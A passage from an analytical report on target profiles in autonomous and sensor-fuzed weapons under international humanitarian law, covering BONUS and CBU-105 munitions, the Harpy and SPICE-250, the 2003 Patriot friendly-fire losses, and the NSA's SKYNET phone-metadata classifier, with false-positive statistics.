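| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Remnants that fail to self-destruct |

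The Orkan rocket that hit Zagreb fails the first condition because it carried 288 bomblets. The exemption was written with sensor-fuzed munitions in mind, in which a sensor triggers the warhead. The usual examples are two artillery shells, the Franco-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155.

A BONUS shell opens above the target area and releases two submunitions. *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (Gerhardsson, 2002), a presentation to an American weapons symposium, describes how they search for targets. Each submunition falls at 45 metres per second while spinning 15 times a second. Its sensor points 30 degrees from the spin axis, so it traces a circle on the ground. From 175 metres up, the circle's radius is about 100 metres (175 × tan 30°). The submunition drops three metres per turn, which shrinks the radius by about 1.7 metres (3 × tan 30°). The sensor therefore sweeps an inward spiral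 with turns close enough that at least one should cross any tank inside it. It covers 32,000 square metres in about four seconds, and the warhead fires as soon as the sensor registers a target.

The target profile combines several measurements. According to the manufacturer's brochure, *155mm BONUS* (BAE Systems, 2017), the shell compares heat at several infrared wavelengths with readings from a profile sensor to separate "combat-worthy targets from false targets". The SMArt 155 combines infrared with radar and a radiometer, which detects natural microwave radiation, according to slides from its co-developer, Diehl BGT Defence (2008). Metal stands out from the ground in the radiometer's readings because it reflects the cold sky. Each extra sensor should lower the false-positive rate, since a sun-warmed rock may give off as much heat as a tank but is not metallic. A lorry with its engine running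 is harder to exclude because it is warm, metallic and vehicle-sized.

### What "single target object" guarantees

Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014), which implements the Convention on Cluster Munitions, renders the convention's phrase "single target object" as "a target that is a single object". On that reading, the condition limits each submunition to one object but does not require that object to be military, so a school bus or a tank in a museum would satisfy it. The drafters could hardly have required more of a sensor that measures only heat and shape.

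The word "designed" also makes the condition depend on what the engineers intended. The Convention sets no maximum rate of false alarms. It requires self-destruction but sets no maximum failure rate for it, whereas the Protocol does for mines.

The exemption is still defensible because BONUS strikes much less ground than the Orkan. One Orkan rocket scatters its bomblets over about two hectares, while each BONUS submunition searches 3.2 hectares but strikes at most one point. In the qualification firing that Gerhardsson reports, 14 shells produced 16 hits, so an army would need few shells to stop an armoured column.

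The same firing gives a rare public figure for error. Of 25 submunitions with targets in their search area, 19 detected a target, three fired at a false one and three self-destructed on hitting the ground. Precision was 86% (19 of 22), but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%. If the gunners misjudge where the enemy is and the search area contains no targets, precision will drop to zero. False alarms will continue, probably at a higher rate because no tank ends the search early.

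An American shell of the same type performed worse when soldiers used field methods than in controlled tests. *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), states that the shell performed well in controlled firings at 15 km. In 1998 soldiers fired 120 rounds at 19.4 km using field methods, and the shell did not achieve the required number of kills. Engineers in the controlled firings had used wind data from the target area, which troops in combat would not have, and in the 1998 test wind carried some submunitions away from their targets. In separate trials at long range, submunition reliability was 0.44, against a requirement of 0.80. A test of the design alone would not have revealed these problems, though they involved missing the right targets rather than hitting wrong ones.

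The wartime evidence is mainly about the CBU-105, an American bomb that the Saudi-led coalition used in Yemen. The Convention bans it because it releases 40 submunitions, although these have infrared sensors, self-destruction and self-deactivation, like those in the exempt shells. American export rules required a failure rate below 1%, but Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) documents at least three attacks that left canisters on the ground with submunitions still attached. In one of them, a guard at a fort described at least 20 unexploded submunitions. At a 1% failure rate, we would expect that many from about 50 bombs. Investigators go where people report remnants, so their findings cannot give an overall failure rate, but they make a rate below 1% hard to believe.

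The evidence of misidentification is weaker. A company spokesman said the weapon was made to attack armoured vehicles, yet Human Rights Watch found none, intact or destroyed, at the sites it documented. Witnesses to an attack on the port of al-Hayma in December 2015 told Human Rights Watch that the wind blew the parachutes towards a fishing village. Submunitions hit houses there and wounded a woman, her four-year-old daughter and a 15-year-old boy. Nobody established whether the sensors had mistaken the houses for vehicles or the submunitions had drifted and exploded. Residents elsewhere had heard of a strike on a military truck with a family inside. If that second-hand account is true, the weapon may have correctly matched the truck to its target profile and still killed civilians.

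### Two ways to limit the same error

The cluster exemption is meant to lower the false-positive rate by requiring a narrower trigger, while the mine Protocol is meant to lower the number of civilians within the weapon's reach by controlling the environment. The time involved helps explain why many states accept sensor-fuzed shells and reject anti-personnel mines. A gunner needs to know what will be in a few hectares for four seconds, a minute or two after firing, whereas an army must keep civilians out of a minefield for months or years.

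A shell can still land among civilian lorries during those four seconds, and the Convention does not limit where an army may fire an exempt munition. The general rules on attack govern that, and the ICRC argues that a sensor fuze or a self-deactivation device does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. Its proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore limit both what may trigger a weapon and where it may be used.

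## One target or a class of targets: the Harpy and the SPICE-250

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal. Its operator has usually located a particular radar before firing at it, so the attack has a specific military objective in the traditional sense of one person or object. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it detects something to strike, can destroy the same radar with a similar seeker, but its operator may have chosen only a type of radar and an area to search. Lawyers disagree about whether that operator has directed the attack at a specific objective.

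### What people fix and what the weapon decides

The Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is the standard example. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a University of Exeter working paper, explains how it works. Before launch, people compile a library of signals from known hostile air-defence radars, decide how certain a match must be, and program an area to search. They don't need to know where the radars are. The Harpy flies to the area, orbits, and compares each radar signal it receives with the library. When a signal matches, the weapon dives on the radar without a person confirming the target. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

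A Harpy mission can last up to nine hours, according to Palladyne AI's product page *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, while a BONUS submunition searches for about four seconds. A commander who launches a Harpy therefore has to anticipate which radars might transmit during a much longer period, and usually across a much larger area.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from another Israeli manufacturer, Rafael, with a 75 kg warhead and a range of up to 100 km. According to the defence publisher Janes, the bomb finds a fixed target by comparing its camera image with reference data stored for that mission, so it looks for one particular place. In 2019 Rafael unveiled a second method, automatic target recognition, which compares the image with learned features of a type of target. In *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs*, an article for the news site C4ISRNET,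 Frantzman and Atherton (2019) report that this feature relies on uploaded 3D models and deep learning, and that the bomb can separate a convoy of interest from vehicles it has "learned" to ignore.

EDR Magazine's *Rafael unveils new artificial intelligence and deep learning technologies in SPICE 250* reproduces Rafael's account, in which the pilot selects a target type during the flight and allocates a target to each bomb. The bomb then homes in on "the pre-defined target", either by itself or with a person involved. Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine* adds that, for a longer-range version, automated mission planning, instead of the pilot, can define the target's type and location. Someone can abort the attack or redirect the bomb over a data link until a few seconds before impact.

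Frantzman and Atherton asked Rafael whether the bomb would choose another target if it could not find its assigned one. Gideon Weiss, a marketing manager, replied that this depended on the customer's policies and rules of engagement. Automatic selection of a secondary target was only a possible upgrade.

Sari models a more autonomous weapon on the SPICE-250. He assumes that it searches an area for several categories of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions are unknown at launch. These assumed capabilities go well beyond those Rafael describes, as the table shows.

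| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Rafael's account | Sari's assumed scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the type of target | People, before launch | Pilot or mission planning, before or during flight | People, before launch, for several types |
| Build the profile | People compile a signal library | People supply models and data, and software learns features | As in Rafael's account |
| Choose the individual target | Weapon | Pilot or mission planning | Weapon |
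| Rank several candidates | Not among the tasks described | Unnecessary while each bomb has its own target | Weapon, by criteria people set |
| Confirm before impact | Weapon | Weapon, or a person over the data link | Weapon |

In the use that Rafael describes, the SPICE-250 may not be an autonomous weapon, because the current Geneva draft would exclude a system when people determine its specific target. In practice, it may differ less from the Harpy than this suggests. FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* reports that the bomb is intended mainly for moving targets. At subsonic speed, the bomb takes at least five minutes to cover 100 km, and in that time a lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers 5 km. A profile of a type cannot by itself distinguish between two lorries of the same model. Unless someone updates the target's position,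 the bomb may select a different lorry that matches the profile. It would then have selected a member of a class, even though the pilot had allocated an individual target.

### Whether a class can be "specific"

Some experts at the 2022 workshop in Stockholm thought a specific military objective could be a "class of objectives" or a "specific target group". Bruun and colleagues also cite a United States commentary from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons for this view. On this reading, a commander who launches a Harpy against enemy air-defence radars has directed it at a specific objective, because the radars as a class are the objective.

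A class can be as broad as anyone likes. Enemy air-defence radars are a class, but so are enemy vehicles, and the treaty does not define how narrow a class must be to count as specific. Bruun and colleagues want states to clarify how general a target profile may be. Even naming a narrow class, such as one model of tank, would not be enough if the weapon's target profile is engine heat, because the weapon will still attack buses.

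Good evidence supports the traditional reading, on which the objective is one person or object. Sari points out that the Protocol's rules on doubt apply to individual people and objects. He also cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. In 2009 the ICTY's appeals judges rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and insisted that military and civilian be distinguished case by case.

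Requiring somebody to know the individual target at launch would go further. It would rule out using a Harpy to search for warship radars over the open sea, far from any civilian transmitter that might match its library. Yet Article 51(4) covers only attacks of a nature to strike military and civilian objects "without distinction", and this one would strike only warships. The United States avoids that result by accepting, as Bruun and colleagues report, that a weapon may engage "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" at activation, as long as it stays within a set profile and area.

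The American formula is more convincing than either extreme. A class can guide the search, but each object the weapon strikes must itself be a military objective. The formula doesn't specify who must judge whether an object qualifies, or when.

Article 51(5)(a), the treaty counterpart of customary Rule 13, provides a separate argument against the class reading. A bombardment is indiscriminate under this article if the attacker treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as a single one and they lie in a city, town, village or other area with "a similar concentration of civilians or civilian objects". Some experts in Stockholm cautioned that this prohibition could make it unlawful to program an autonomous weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission.

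The argument does not support so broad a conclusion. The condition excludes the open sea and the empty desert, where armed forces can most easily justify these weapons. Even in a town, the rule mainly concerns damage to the ground between the targets. A bomber crew that flattens a whole district to hit two barracks a kilometre apart has treated them as one objective and destroyed the houses in between. Two Harpies that each dive on a different radar in the same town leave the houses between the radars standing, although the same library entry may have led to both strikes. The rule would apply to a weapon that detected several radars and scattered bomblets over the entire neighbourhood.

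The condition also does not make merging targets lawful in every case where there are few civilians. Article 51(5) introduces its examples with the words "among others", so an attack that matches none of them can still be indiscriminate under the general definition.

### The four elements of verification

Sari divides the Article 57 duty to verify targets into four elements and asks who carries out each one when an army uses a Harpy.

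| Element | What it involves | With the Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Collecting facts about a possible target and its surroundings | The weapon receives radar signals and adds them to what people already know |
| Reliability assessment | Judging how far to trust those facts | The weapon tests the match against a level of certainty that people set |
| Legal characterisation | Deciding whether the target is a military objective | People decide before launch, for the whole category |
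| Individuation | Confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the other steps concern | The weapon links a particular radar to the category |

Legal characterisation is the only element that the treaty states expressly. Sari derives the others from the word "verify", the drafting history and military practice. Individuation matters most for his argument. Mobile rocket launchers may be military objectives as a class, but that does not establish that an object detected by a sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. Sari takes "the objectives to be attacked" in Article 57 to mean the actual people or objects that the attacker will strike.

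NATO's targeting procedure supports him. Headquarters staff first assess a target from a folder of intelligence, sometimes weeks before the attack. Just before striking, the crew must make a "positive identification", confirming that what they see is the target in the folder. Under Danish and Norwegian military manuals, too, the duty to verify a target does not end when it is put on an approved list. This is good evidence that armies treat verification as a duty that lasts until the strike, but NATO designed the procedure for human crews, and it does not settle whether software may take over the last step.

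In Sari's SPICE-250 scenario, people still decide in advance which categories are lawful targets, but the weapon does more of the remaining work. It classifies vehicles by their appearance, ranks them, and must track the chosen vehicle as it moves through traffic. If the software switches to a neighbouring lorry while tracking, the earlier identification no longer applies to the vehicle the weapon will hit.

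### When verification must be complete

Sari concludes that verification cannot be complete when a person activates an autonomous weapon, because at that moment there is no individual target to verify. The ICRC instead requires commanders to assess every possible strike before activation, because it holds that people cannot leave it to a machine to determine whether a strike is lawful. It accepts that commanders can make this assessment only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings, including the types of target.

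Sari argues that this position leads to a dilemma. If only people may verify targets, and people cannot verify an individual target that nobody has selected yet, then no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. A few scholars accept that result, but the ICRC and most states do not. He thinks the alternative is to concede that a machine may carry out part of the legal assessment.

The dilemma does not always hold, because a commander can sometimes verify every possible target without knowing which one the weapon will strike. If every transmitter in the area that could match the Harpy's library is an enemy air-defence radar, and will remain one throughout the mission, then whichever one the Harpy hits will be a lawful target. The Harpy still selects the individual radar, but it cannot select a civilian object.

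That kind of advance verification becomes difficult when many civilian objects are present. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass through the search area and the profile has an independent 1% chance of wrongly matching each one. The chance that none matches is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000. The ICRC's standard is therefore realistic for a Harpy over the sea but would rule out most versions of Sari's scenario on a busy road.

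Sari's account also has a weakness because, as he acknowledges, Article 57 requires an effort but does not guarantee a result. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall might argue that nothing more was feasible after launch, and that the duty was therefore met. Accepting that argument would let an army reduce its duty by buying weapons without a data link. Sari can reply that the choice of weapon is part of the attack, so a weapon that nobody can recall must be good enough to meet the duty without further human control.

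Proportionality raises the same problem of timing. Nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm of a strike without knowing where it will happen and who is nearby. Sari sees three options:

- The weapon can send its data to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack.
- It can make the assessment itself, which he considers beyond current AI.
- It can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which severely limits its military use.

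None of these options suits the Harpy well. Its seeker detects radar signals, so a radar's signal can match the library just as well beside an apartment block as in the desert. Whether or not Sari's theory of verification is right, people who launch a Harpy have to assess the danger to bystanders beforehand, as the ICRC says, because the weapon cannot assess it later.

### Whether a person has to do the verifying

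Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and several experts in Stockholm took this to mean human beings. Bruun and colleagues quote one as saying "the law does not bite on machines". That reading doesn't by itself require people to carry out every step personally. Sari cites the lawyers Tim McFarland, who finds no explicit requirement that a human complete the steps directly, and William Boothby, who considers Article 57 "agnostic" on the point. Sari agrees that the duty belongs to people but holds that the treaty lets them choose their instruments.

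He supports this with the French text, arguing that its phrase "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque" is not confined to natural persons. That argument is thin, since in French, too, planning and deciding are ordinarily done by people. A better argument is that soldiers already depend on instruments to verify targets. A crew that identifies an aircraft by its electronic reply relies on a machine for the decisive fact and remains responsible for that reliance.

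Sari argues that if a person can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. A pilot with a clear video picture from a SPICE-250 and enough time to abort would therefore have to use both to check the target. But if involving a person would slow the attack so much that it lost its military advantage, Sari would allow a sufficiently capable system to perform all four elements.

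The rule on doubt is a harder test for Sari's view. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and a similar presumption applies to objects normally used for civilian purposes. Sari argues that a system implements this rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. Most of the experts in Stockholm would accept such a setting only as an extra safeguard, not as a replacement for human judgement.

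The experts' caution makes statistical sense. Norway's military manual permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. At the same setting, the system in the earlier table would meet that standard where one object in ten is a target, because 91% of its flags would be right, but fail it where one in 100 is, because only 48% would be. Using a confidence level to measure legal doubt therefore requires an estimate of how common targets are in the area. Software could make that estimate, but it would need information from outside the image it is classifying.

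### Why a radar signal is closer to the law than an image

An air-defence radar contributes to the fighting by transmitting a signal that helps the enemy find aircraft and guide missiles towards them, so a matching signal is evidence both of what the object is and that it is operating at that moment. Sari therefore writes that the Harpy confirms its target "by the very feature that defines the category". The radar is also a military objective by nature, so its status is less likely to change during the search than that of a building or vehicle that soldiers are using temporarily.

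Sari's phrase slightly overstates the case, because the signal does not establish that the radar is hostile. A signature can identify a radar's model, but both sides in a war may own the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with the S-300 air-defence system. An enemy can also build a decoy that transmits a copy of the signal. The signature is still a proxy feature for ownership, but a mistake about ownership is more likely to destroy a friendly radar or a decoy than to kill civilians. Civilian ships, airports and weather stations also use radar, so an accurate library is essential.

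Learned image features are further from the legal category. Missile launchers tend to share a shape, but the shape itself does not contribute to military action. Deep-learning software learns whatever visual patterns separated targets from other objects in its training data. Some of these patterns may come from the launcher, such as the tubes on its roof, and others from the terrain in the pictures. A lorry carrying pipes could match enough of the patterns to be identified as a target, and so could a burnt-out launcher that no longer offers any military advantage.

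Weiss told Frantzman and Atherton that "recognition probability" becomes more robust when the modelling data are more representative of the target. This claim is about recall, the share of real targets that the system recognises. The rate at which the system mistakes civilian lorries for launchers depends on how well the data also cover the lorries the bomb will encounter, and more pictures of launchers may do little to reduce that rate.

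Weiss also said that Rafael must update the recognition software faster than the enemy can conceal its forces or change their appearance. If an enemy disguises its launchers as delivery lorries, an update that helps the software recognise them again is likely to make it match more real delivery lorries too, which would endanger civilians. The enemy would share the blame for that danger, but the attacker would still have to verify its targets.

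Sari worries that a weapon said to "learn" its targets might adjust its own profile and so change the legal category that people had approved. Rafael's account gives little reason to think that the SPICE-250 does this in flight. The software learns target features before the strike, and later training can use recordings from earlier launches. An update between missions can still change what the bomb matches, so a false-positive rate measured before the update may no longer be accurate.

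A single weapon can use both kinds of profile. A radar crew can defeat the Harpy by switching off the radar. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller munition that combines a radar seeker with visible-light and infrared cameras so that it can strike "emitting and non-emitting targets". If the signal stops, a Harpy would break off its attack, but this weapon can continue, guided by the target's appearance alone. A commander who had checked only the signal library would not know how often the cameras mistake a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle.

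## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: a broad profile among friendly aircraft

Air-defence radar crews face the reverse of the Harpy's problem, because they need a target profile for the anti-radiation missiles that home in on their radars. They have perhaps a minute to act on it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

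A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The contractor adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to defend against the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works much lower down, among aircraft.

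### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile struck it and killed the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's Board of Inquiry found.

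The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. A symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

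The target profile therefore combined how an object flew with its failure to answer. The board did not publish the speeds, heights or angles involved, but it explained that the criteria were "very broad" because they had to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and matched to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

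Failure to answer an IFF challenge is a poor proxy for hostility, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder cannot answer either. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The battery could send encrypted challenges but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, but if the transponder had lost all power, it may have been unable to answer in either mode.

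The crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

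Investigators disagreed about which failure mattered most. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that a British coroner criticised the crew's training and the battery's position so close to a busy flight path. A reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the shot, but the armed forces already knew that IFF often failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that the encrypted mode had performed badly in many training exercises. A profile that relies on a transponder should allow for such a common fault.

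### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The system could still classify a track as hostile, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

The safeguard failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, the system registered a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for the missile, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

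The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, which differs on two points: two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre deliberately ordered the launch. If Central Command is right, this was a second case of a profile that an aircraft could match. In Hawley's account, the system flagged something that wasn't there, so narrower flight criteria might have made no difference. The Defense Science Board warned that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes of such incidents, so the Tornado is better evidence about the breadth of a profile.

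Central Command also found that the matching reports made all three sites more confident. That confidence would have been justified if their errors had been independent. If each site then had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a false missile at a given moment, all three would do so together once in a billion. But a cause that misled all three at once, such as the same software misreading the same jet, could raise that chance to nearly one in 1,000. The sites needed a different kind of evidence. The court order *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008) records an argument by Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, that an airborne radar aircraft had such evidence, since it was correctly tracking the jet as friendly, but that the military had not connected Patriot to the rest of the air-defence system.

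### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while up to 62 Patriot fire units were deployed. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they had to defend in that period. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one.

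Nine correct engagements and two wrong ones give a precision of 82%. The false-positive rate behind that figure was tiny, about one wrongful engagement per 20,000 sorties. Keeping the nine correct engagements fixed and varying the rate shows how little room for error there was:

| Wrongful engagements per sortie | Expected friendly aircraft engaged | Share of all engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
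| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

To reach 99% precision, the batteries would have needed a rate of about one in 450,000, or one lost aircraft in eleven such wars.

These rates are rough because two events are too few to estimate a rate closely. The long-run average could be anywhere from about 0.2 to seven aircraft per 41,000 sorties. The rate also depends on whether the denominator is sorties or observations. Several batteries could track the same flight, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If there were two million observations, the same two errors would be a rate of one in a million observations, compared with about one in 20,000 sorties.

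The overall precision also hides a difference between the two kinds of missile. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes Central Command's 21 April list of the munitions Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait: two types of ballistic missile, some unguided rockets and one cruise missile. The list contains no anti-radiation missile. On that evidence, the class that the software assigned to the Tornado had a base rate of zero, so the profile's precision for that class was also zero.

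The Defense Science Board describes only one attack on a Patriot battery, by an American aircraft that misidentified the battery as an enemy missile system.

### What a narrower profile would have changed

A friendly aircraft matched the anti-radiation missile profile only if it flew like such a missile and its transponder did not answer. Assume that one sortie in 100 flew that way at some point within a battery's view, and that one in 400 had a transponder that did not answer. If the two were independent, one sortie in 40,000 would have met both conditions, or about one aircraft in the whole war. The Tornado is the only recorded loss under this profile, so the assumed figures are at least of the right order of magnitude.

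Flight criteria ten times as selective would have reduced the expected loss to 0.1 aircraft. They would have had no drawback if the enemy fired no anti-radiation missiles, but otherwise they could have missed some real ones. Suppose the broad profile recognised 95% of these missiles and the narrower one 80%. The narrower profile would then save 0.9 aircraft over the war but miss an extra 0.15 missiles for each one the enemy fired. If each missed missile destroyed a battery, and losing a battery was as bad as losing an aircraft, the two profiles would be equally good when the enemy fired six missiles. If a commander thought losing a battery was twice as bad, because the troops behind it would be exposed to ballistic missiles, the number would be three.

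The Board of Inquiry's proposal is better than this trade-off suggests, because removing the missile types Iraq did not have need not exclude any of the others, whereas tightening every limit will exclude some missiles of every type. The new risk is faulty intelligence. If Iraq had secretly bought a foreign missile, a profile built from its known arsenal might have excluded it. Someone would also have to rebuild the profile for each new enemy, and the battery in Kuwait had arrived with criteria meant for missiles worldwide.

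If transponders went silent a tenth as often, the expected loss would also fall to 0.1 aircraft. Hostile missiles would be no harder to recognise, since a missile cannot answer an encrypted challenge. Waiting a few seconds longer would have helped the Tornado too, but it would leave a crew less time to hit a real missile.

Patriots did miss some threats in Iraq. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) cites an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, which found that the batteries could not handle Iraqi Seersucker cruise missiles flying close to the ground. The problem was their low altitude, so a broader anti-radiation profile would not have caught them. The score of nine out of nine covers only ballistic missiles heading for defended areas.

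### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, made the most drastic change. After the second loss, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". The batteries fired no more missiles during the campaign and shot down no more friendly aircraft. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

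Other changes aimed to keep the system useful. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors, better links between air-defence systems and more control for operators. The US Army added oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks that perhaps the most important change was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. He also writes that the Army did not make training much longer, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software.

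The Pentagon's testers largely agree with him. In its report for 2013, DOT&E found that the latest software performed better against some threats and worse against others, and that training was inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the two previous tests. By 2018 the Army had newer software with better identification, an improved IFF mode and measures against false tracks. DOT&E judged it at least as effective as the previous version, but found that the training problems persisted and that there were new problems in how people worked with the system.

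None of these reports gives a false-positive rate that can be compared with the 2003 figure. The testers repeatedly asked for trials among many different aircraft, the conditions in which the profile had failed. In 2020 DOT&E still considered the simulations of Patriot too weak to support numerical estimates of its effectiveness. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes a real advance, in which approved digital tools fed scenes of full-scale combat into live batteries. Such simulations could in principle include tens of thousands of friendly flights, which no test range can provide.

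Friendly fire remains a wider problem. In *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Toropin (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, but does not identify the weapons used.

### Why no court tested the criteria

The rule against indiscriminate attack protects civilians and civilian objects, so shooting down a friendly military aircraft does not breach it, however broad the target profile. The rule would have been at issue if an airliner with a failed transponder had met the same criteria, because the battery would then have attacked a civilian object that its profile could not distinguish from a missile.

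The losses are still evidence of what happens when a profile moves from one setting to another. The Defense Science Board said Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The mix of non-targets also changed in Kuwait, where aircraft were descending to land near the battery. It is less certain that the anti-radiation profile had ever worked well in its intended setting. In its report for 2016, DOT&E recorded that the Army had postponed a flight test against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because it had no target, and DOT&E was still asking for such a test to validate the simulations.

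Lieutenant White's widow sued Raytheon, alleging that the company knew Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. The suit might have brought the criteria before a judge, but the Secretary of the Army claimed that the classification software, the IFF system and the rules of engagement were state secrets. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the suit in December 2008. He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

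Raytheon had argued that, before the war, the Army knew Patriot could misidentify targets and had set acceptable failure rates for target identification. If so, the Army had a numerical standard, which Article 51(4) lacks, but nobody outside the government can compare the Army's standard with the two aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties.

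## Selecting people from phone data: SKYNET and Lavender

A militant in civilian clothes has no shape, heat pattern or radar signal that sets him apart from his neighbours. Intelligence agencies have therefore built target profiles from people's behaviour, mainly using records of where phones go and which other phones they contact. Much of what outsiders know about this practice concerns two decision-support systems. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants.

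### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked NSA slides from June 2012. The agency's analysts had phone records for a few couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders, and wanted to find others who "behave similarly". They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. They used metadata, which records when, where and with whom a phone connects but not what anyone says. They did not trace calls outward from the known couriers, so the method could in principle find a courier who had never phoned another suspect.

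The analysts computed 80 features for each phone. Couriers' phones, for instance, used more cell towers than most because couriers travel more. A second set of slides, which The Intercept published on the same day, lists other signs that the programme looked for, such as phones that only receive calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that often switch off, and overnight trips. All of these are proxy features, and a salesman who travels overnight and whose phone often runs out of battery would have several of them.

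The first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees that each classify a phone through a series of tests on its features. They tested it on seven known pairs of phone number and SIM card, holding back one pair at a time, training the model to tell the other six from 100,000 random phones, and scoring the pair held back. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

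The NSA's *SKYNET* slides compare the detectors at the threshold where each misses half of the known couriers. There, the simple average wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones, and the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18%. When the analysts also trained on phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

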